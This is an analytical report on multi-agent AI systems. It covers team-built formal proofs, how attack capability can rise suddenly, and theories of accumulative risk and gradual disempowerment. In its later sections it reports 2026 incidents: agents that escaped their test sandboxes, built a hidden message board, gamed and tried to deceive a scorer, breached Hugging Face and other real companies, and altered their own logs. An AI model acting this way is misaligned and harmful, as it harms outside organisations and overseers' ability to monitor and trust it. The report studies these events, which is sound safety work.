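The largest demonstrations of teamwork in 2026 came from mathematics. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. In September Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

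The harness made a large difference. In the early attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed to let agents build on each other's work (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). The platform kept a map of which statements depended on which others, and agents used it to choose what to prove next. It also stored statements and proofs in separate files, which made checking faster, and described each theorem in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it.

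One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. This supervision was light, but people had also chosen the goal, and mathematicians had already published the argument that the agents followed. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents showed that they could translate a known proof on an enormous scale, which is different from discovering one.

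Two months later, Anthropic repeated the project with a stronger model and simpler tools, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | First project | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About a third as many |
| Means of coordination | Prove2Me | A shared database and a standard code repository |
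| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None |

The stronger model no longer needed the specialised platform, but it still had a lot of help. The researchers gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones towards it. They also supplied 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first project had proved. They told one agent to lead and the other 999 to help, and the harness sent the leader 19 reminders to keep going. The instructions therefore already included some of the planning that agents had previously done through Prove2Me. Both the model and the number of agents had changed, so the comparison cannot separate their contributions.

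Results also depended on ordinary infrastructure. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the final run, each agent had its own virtual machine.

People were more involved in the other large project. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The formal proof had to depart significantly from the published one in 34 places. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows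 the 108-milestone blueprint that the agents received at the start.

Formal proof is a nearly ideal job for a team of agents because it divides into thousands of statements, and a computer can check each one. But correct pieces do not necessarily add up to an answer. In November a design company set agents to work on P versus NP, the open problem of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that they proved 457 lemmas in about twenty hours without any sign of getting closer to a solution. Twenty hours is a short time for such a problem, but the case shows why the number of verified results is a poor measure of progress when nobody knows how to reach a solution.

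### When the parts matter more than the model

A better model can quickly overtake a team. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on ARC-AGI-3, where five communicating Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 8.0%. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that teams added less as models improved and that the best single models often beat them.

A good harness can also be of little use until the model improves. The coding company Cognition planned from the start for agents that would work in the cloud for hours, but Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the models were not good enough during Cognition's first year. A Cognition executive says Claude Fable 5 makes the full plan workable. The page promotes Anthropic's product, but Cognition sells a harness and has no obvious reason to understate what harnesses can do.

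Better models mainly replace the parts of a harness that make up for missing skill, such as reminders, detailed plans and some divisions of labour, but they do not replace access. So for harms that depend on access, such as the invoice fraud, the system's permissions can matter more than the choice of model, although the model and harness also affect how likely the system is to misuse those permissions.

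When skill is the obstacle, teamwork matters most on tasks just beyond the best single agent. A team can sometimes do these tasks before any single agent can, if the work can be divided or can build on shared discoveries, progress is easy to check, and the budget is large. The next model may be able to do those tasks alone, but other tasks will be just beyond it. A developer that tests only single agents could therefore underestimate what its current model can do in a well-funded team.

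The model matters more when each step depends closely on the one before, when partial results are hard to judge, or when one agent already does the job well. If a single agent succeeds 90% of the time, a perfect team can raise that by only ten percentage points.

Dangerous tasks differ in the same ways. Breaking into a computer gives fairly clear feedback, because an attack either works or fails. Park and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from 2026 in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent ones. The coordinating agents also used more tokens and searched more widely. Where both groups searched the same code, the cost per vulnerability was similar, so teamwork widened the search without making it clearly more efficient. A long campaign to gain political influence would give slower and more ambiguous feedback, so adding agents would probably help less,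 and the judgement of the model directing them would matter more.

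## Whether gradual assembly brings gradual danger

Companies usually improve models, tools and harnesses a little at a time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records two speakers who think a sudden takeover is unlikely because people will build advanced AI through a gradual, guided process. Their argument assumes that a system's abilities rise as smoothly as its parts improve.

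### Ten steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each step independently succeeds with probability r. The chance of completing the task is then r¹⁰. An agent that can notice a failed step and retry it once does better, because each step then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)².

| Success rate per step | Whole task, no retries | Whole task, one retry per step |
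|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99.9% |

Without retries, increasing r from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of completing the task only from 0.1% to 0.6%. A tester who ran 20 trials at r = 0.6 would still see only failures about 89% of the time. Increasing r from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 percentage points to the chance of completion.

Progress looks smoother when testers measure the length of task an agent can handle. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability r, it has an even chance of completing about 0.69/(1 − r) steps in a row, so halving its failure rate roughly doubles that length. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites METR figures that show steady growth of this kind, with software engineering ability doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If an agent's failure rate per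 step halved at that pace, its success rate on a ten-step task would rise from 11% to 60% in a little over eight months.

Retries bring the steep part of the curve forward, but only if failures have no lasting consequences. An agent with r = 0.8 that can retry forever will always finish eventually. But if each failure has a 50% chance of alerting a defender who stops the agent, it completes each step 89% of the time and the whole task 31% of the time.

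Correlated failures make the curve less steep. If all ten steps succeed or fail together, the chance of completing the task is r, or 80% when r is 0.8. In a milder case, half of all tasks suit the agent (r = 0.95) and half do not (r = 0.65). The average step still succeeds 80% of the time, but the agent completes 31% of tasks, compared with 11% if failures were independent.

Substitutes move the rise much earlier. If any one of ten independent routes is enough and each works with probability r, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰, which is already 65% when r is 10%. A missing part with no substitute delays the rise. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 10%, the whole task succeeds 9% of the time. Raising the tenth step to 90% lifts the total to 82%. A better orchestrator could have a similar effect by suddenly making use of skills that a network already had.

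### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, according to *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line*. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The average rose modestly, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten attempts.

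The ten-step formula describes this result only roughly. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that averaged 16 before its first failure would finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 had never finished, which suggests that a few hard steps stopped it. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, but the samples are too small to show that it was better than the earlier one, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

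The underlying progress was also uneven. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the newest models broke sharply from the earlier trend. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so agents could retry more freely than they could against a well-defended company.

The argument that AI can become dangerous suddenly despite gradual progress is sound for harms that need many steps and have few substitutes. But testers can still have warning of a sudden ability, because counting completed steps shows progress before any attack succeeds. Defenders can also make the task longer. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step, adding ten steps to a ten-step attack cuts its chance of success from 35% to 12%. An agent that can complete an attack would still have to get through the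 later stages of escape, including surviving the response.

For now, unreliability may be a safeguard. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably protects people from an abrupt takeover. He expects companies to close the gap mostly by rebuilding human work around AI. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, became reliable by starting inside fenced-off areas with new roads and sunny weather. Skorburg worries more about this rebuilding than about an AI rebellion. If he is right, the work that makes each step dependable will also tie institutions more closely to AI.

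### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically involving a misaligned superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

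She compares the two using systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect each other. A catastrophe develops in four stages:

1. A perturbation disturbs one part, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. The disturbance spreads through connections, as when a trading error sets off automated responses in a market.
3. The effects cascade. Some failures overload other parts, and some feed back and make the original problem worse.
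4. The system reaches a threshold at which a small further disturbance changes how the whole system behaves.

On the decisive route, one superintelligence causes the disturbance and can reach nearly every important system. Each resource it gains helps it gain more. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause local problems that spread through particular groups of institutions, and each problem leaves society less able to absorb the next.

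Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, and people who no longer trust official information do not cooperate. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

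The scenario is an imperfect example of the hypothesis because it doesn't show how much the earlier damage contributed. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the scenario's simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. She responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent.

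The 2008 financial crisis is a closer precedent for the slow loss of resilience. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains that banks had cut their cash reserves over decades. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter regulation. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell too low. A system like this may produce few accidents before the large one, which is a problem for supporters of AI regulation who hope that a serious accident will persuade governments to act. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well the whole system would withstand a shock, as central banks now do with stress tests.

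She also explains why risks may never prompt precautions. Suppose regulators would block any decision that carried at least a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each of 100 decisions to deploy AI adds 0.1%. No single decision would reach the limit, but together they would carry a risk of about 9.5%. The same problem can arise with decisive risk if developers build a series of systems, each only slightly more advanced than the last.

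### How institutions could come to need people less

Accumulative risk ends in a collapse, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen while the economy grows and public services improve.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions need their work and cooperation. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms pay people because they need workers, and make what people want because people have wages to spend.

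If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge may lose to firms that do not. Wages shrink, so people have less influence on what the economy produces. This process can start before AI is able to do the work, because people have less reason to learn a task they expect AI to take over, and employers have less reason to train them.

States depend on people in three ways that AI could weaken:

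- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and willing to pay. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can afford to respond to them less. Taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect.
- **Security.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that harms their families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove much of this restraint.
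- **Law.** Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, people might be unable to understand it without AI help.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another can merely move the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become more dependent on the state at a time when it needs them less. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

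Disempowerment varies in severity. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich but lose their influence over where society is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they may be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that test, a society that relied heavily on AI but could still reverse course would not have suffered an existential catastrophe.

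No AI system in this account needs to disobey anyone. The argument rests on history and economic reasoning. Its best precedent is the oil states, though even they still need people to run their armies and ministries. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions today are well enough aligned with people for the argument's starting point to hold.

### Joining AI to an institution

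When the company let its office assistant make payments, it added a capability that an administrator can list, test in an isolated copy of the system and revoke in minutes. If the company then dismisses its bookkeeper, it also loses a person who could question a bill, refuse to pay it or report fraud. A list of the assistant's permissions would not show this loss.

Many actions by institutions require people's cooperation, which is a precondition in the terms of Spera's rules for combining capabilities. AI can substitute for that cooperation. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to comply, and each does so independently with probability 0.8. The order succeeds 11% of the time. If AI systems that always comply replace five of the officials, it succeeds 33% of the time, and if they replace all ten, it always succeeds. The same arithmetic makes a long attack difficult and a large bureaucracy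 hard to misuse, as long as its members can refuse. AI systems that refused unlawful orders would preserve some of this protection, but it would then depend on whoever controlled their training.

The change is also harder to test and reverse, since nobody can try it first on an isolated copy of a country. An institution that wants to bring people back must find some who still have the skills, and it may have to compete with institutions that kept using AI.

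Replacement could begin before agents are fully independent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, influence could shift while people still hold the jobs.

The pace also depends on how an industry is organised. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to show that smooth progress in AI can displace people gradually or abruptly. Firms that mix people and machines can reduce their human share continuously, but if each firm uses only people or only machines, the human firms can disappear abruptly once machine production becomes cheaper.

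### A critique of the gradual scenarios

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that neither Kasirzadeh's scenario nor that of Kulveit and colleagues is likely to unfold as described. He credits both with bringing economics, politics and culture into a debate that had focused on technology. But he thinks they still treat technology as the main force and people as its passive recipients, a view known as technological determinism.

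His central complaint concerns feedback. In both accounts, he says, each harm makes the next one worse, and nothing pushes back. He describes several social processes that could slow, reverse or split the path:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe is happening. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. In the same way, whether AI really caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames it.
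- **Collective action.** English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in 1830–1834. In 2023, striking Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI facing a bloc of people it has excluded.
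- **Early choices.** Some decisions are hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a contest between railway widths, and choices about open or closed AI models could have similarly lasting effects.
- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and protect workers differently, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.
- **Attachment and resentment.** Some people will form bonds with AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI restricts their freedom and will resist it.

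Jedlička calls one possible outcome a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because people acted on it to prevent that outcome.

A simple calculation gives his case some support. If a smooth decline had to pass ten independent turning points, with a 90% chance of staying on course at each, it would pass all ten only 35% of the time. But a society could also reach disempowerment through strikes, elections and wars, so disempowerment may be more likely than a smooth decline.

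Both accounts include more resistance than Jedlička suggests. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes society's capacity to correct itself as weakening but still present. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and redistribution. Jedlička acknowledges that they consider revolt, but says they mention it only in passing and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

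The best reply is that Kulveit and colleagues are explaining why resistance would stop working even if many people resisted. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. Hollywood's writers had leverage because studios needed scripts, and a studio that could produce equally good ones without them would have had less reason to negotiate. Jedlička's historical examples all come from periods when institutions depended on people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, adds that people could lose both their leverage and their ability to object. In his account, institutions come to see human deliberation as too slow and delegate more to AI, and people who no longer make such decisions lose the skill to challenge them.

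This reply works better for the later stages than the early ones. If people anticipate the danger, they can act while employers, armies and tax offices still need them, and the idea of a social singularity is a reason to expect they might. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition will displace those who hold back, but nobody has measured whether this pressure is strong enough to overcome determined resistance in every major country. The critique therefore weakens the case for a smooth, worldwide decline much more than the case for the mechanism itself.

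Jedlička also limits his claims. He offers no procedure for building better scenarios, and he accepts that an AI takeover could happen regardless of public debate. He grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order.

### Gradual causes, visible warnings and sudden harm

People who call a danger gradual may mean that its causes build up slowly, that its warning signs appear slowly, or that the harm itself arrives slowly, and any one of these can be true without the others.

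| Account | Causes | Visible warnings | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task with many necessary steps | Gradual gains in reliability | Gradual if testers count steps, sudden if they count only completed tasks | Can begin suddenly |
| Decisive risk | Gradual or sudden | Possibly few, if an agent hides its aims | Sudden |
| Accumulative risk | Gradual loss of resilience | Scattered, and easy to dismiss while society absorbs each shock | Smaller harms first, then a sudden collapse |
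| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual replacement of people | Mixed, since growth can hide the loss | Mostly gradual |
| Jedlička's alternative | Gradual adoption and sudden social reactions | Open conflict | Differs between countries |

The sceptics in *Why They Disagree* infer gradual harm from gradual causes, but this does not follow. It would be just as wrong to assume that every gradual cause has a hidden threshold. A system's abilities can rise quite evenly when there are enough substitutes or correlated failures, and mixed firms can replace people at a fairly even pace too.

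Warnings of slow harm are harder to use even when they exist. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons. Slow harm has no striking event to draw attention. It is hard to attribute, because loneliness may lead a person to use an AI companion more, the companion may make the person lonelier, or both. It is also hard to measure, because researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

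Some indicators may even improve as the danger grows. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. A government that watched only wages would see improvement during the years when workers still had the most power to change course.

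## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during security tests. In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline of that attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

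### Impossible tasks and notes in a shared service

OpenAI trains and tests its models in isolated environments. Agents there often need to install software, so the company ran its own copy of Artifactory, a storage service for software packages. This let agents get packages without contacting the internet. Many of the environments used the same service, and OpenAI gave them a shared login.

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, which it could not open without the internet. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for another way, tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not download. It reasoned that other agents might have a copy, and left a note in Artifactory: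 "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by mid-May they were using Artifactory as a message board. The shared login already let them read and write files, so they did not need a software flaw to do this.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, relying partly on information from the board. On 26 June, agents in a security test used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw agents exchanging messages through Artifactory, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

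The agents' heavy use then overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. This time, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control. OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the weak points it knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

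Replacing Artifactory erased the messages, but the models retained what they had learned. The message board and the unintended internet access had existed while OpenAI was training the model behind most of the later attack. When the company reviewed the written reasoning from one of that model's training runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training. Agents had also increasingly searched their surroundings for tools they were not supposed to use. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which can reinforce the behaviour.

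### The attack on Hugging Face

The July test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not give access to the flag. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Time probably mattered as well as difficulty, since agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often, and an agent with an impossible task has no natural stopping point.

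OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, also previously unknown flaw. Late that evening, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the new copy of Artifactory. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

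The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. They did not submit it right away because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive OpenAI's scorer, although it made no such check and they could have received full marks immediately.

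On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens that had leaked into a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. By 13 July, they had downloaded four private code repositories and run commands on 41 production workers, the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They had also taken over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

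Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect, but do not know, that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to discover that agents were attacking its own systems, and on 20 July it connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach. This alert came nearly eight days after an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and 22 days after the June alert. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

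### A boundary, a crossing and outside victims

The attack has the basic features of the escape model, because agents crossed a boundary OpenAI had set and harmed an outside company. It gave analysts a real adversary, one that used stolen credentials and borrowed computing power, to compare with Bollinger and colleagues' profile of a rogue agent.

The agents also knew that they were taking a test. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to take part because the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart the company's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. The investigators searched the agents' transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person,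 but none did.

The case fits the escape model less well at the beginning and end of the chain. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed little interest in self-preservation. OpenAI describes no attempt to copy a model's weights out of the company. The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. This was also not a treacherous turn, because the agents stated their plans openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI could have read.

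The attack outlasted the agents that started it, though not in the way the escape model usually predicts. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator control of Artifactory. Other agents that day exploited a publicly known operating system flaw to reach further into OpenAI's infrastructure. The first group's discoveries persisted, and a model that had no part in them could still use them, whereas in Bostrom's analysis copies of the agents persist.

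### Separate runs that built on each other's finds

The assembly model focuses on the connections between the agents. Each agent had an isolated environment and seemingly harmless permissions to install software, but those permissions also let it leave messages, and Artifactory is not designed to hide users' activity from one another. In terms of Spera's rules, combining isolated agents with a shared place to write produced a new capability, communication.

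The shared login made this easy in May and June. OpenAI had removed the login from new work by the time agents built the July board, but this did not keep the agents apart, because the storage was still shared and they found another way to write to it.

The board also changed how individual agents behaved. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total. But of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in. The chance that an agent would attack Hugging Face therefore depended heavily on whether it had found the others, which a calculation that treats each run as independent would leave out.

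The attack grew out of several agents' work. The agent that founded the board suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. A second agent found some a day later and then discovered how to extract data from a server. A third reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. A fourth was the first to run commands on the servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

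The agents produced an orchestrator that nobody had designed. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and it received the founder's notes. It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, mostly for projects to deceive the scorer. While active, it issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The investigators traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received an assignment that originated with the orchestrator.

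Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin the agents' own tasks. In one exchange, a coordinator approved an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. Such experiments let the group learn things that no agent could have learned alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles that answer. Some volunteers arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped.

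Wijk and colleagues believe that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached several of these milestones alone. They base this judgement on the records. Nobody ran the same number of isolated agents for comparison, although Park and colleagues did so in their study of teamwork. The argument is strongest for the experiments on the scorer, where a lone agent faces a barrier that more skill would not remove.

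The argument is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, which is not among the investigators' listed milestones. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the breach to one instance of its internal model, while the outside investigators say different agents were responsible for the first data leak and the first commands. If OpenAI is right, one agent had much of the necessary skill, and the board mainly provided leads, credentials and help from other agents.

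Nearly all the agents were instances of one general-purpose model, not narrow specialists, so the case is not an example of patchwork AGI either. It is closer to the connected copies Ngo described in 2020. The agents did not always cooperate well. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off an action nobody wanted, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

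### Two explanations of the motive

Both reports describe the attack as a product of reward hacking, in which an agent seeks a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. They differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to deceive it. Many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

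The investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason the agents gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
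| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave both of the reasons that the two reports emphasise. When asked to pick a main reason for each agent, the AI systems chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent looking for records of earlier attempts might have wanted to copy an answer or to see how the scorer had judged it. The evidence favours the investigators' account, but not by enough to rule out OpenAI's.

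The difference affects which precautions would have helped. If the agents were mainly trying to get answers, keeping the solutions away from them or removing the impossible tasks might have been enough. If they were mainly trying to deceive the scorer, they would also have had a reason to attack any system that might reveal how the scorer worked, including OpenAI's own.

Neither motive fully explains why some agents volunteered. An agent that gives up its own task to inform others is not simply maximising its own score. Some volunteers reasoned that they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their chances, but others wrote that they wanted to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the improvised message board.

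### Limits of the outside investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI did not pay them, though it provided about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first notes in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI responded. For these matters, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

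The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They also had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack, so they could not test how it would behave under different conditions.

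The records are slightly unreliable because agents had altered some of the recorded results of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some details of how it had trained the internal model. The investigators state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where marked. Wijk and colleagues knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge in a footnote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

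The main facts are nonetheless well supported. The messages and transcripts largely agree, and Hugging Face found signs of OpenAI's agents in its own investigation. The counts of messages and agents are more reliable than the explanations of the agents' goals, which depend on AI systems' interpretation of other AI systems' reasoning.

### Anthropic's accidental internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six, about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. If Anthropic had checked only a random sample of 1,000 runs, it would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six.

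In each test, a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose website shared the fictional target's name. In four separate runs it realised that the company was real and carried on, in some cases because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
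- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for software written in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its database.
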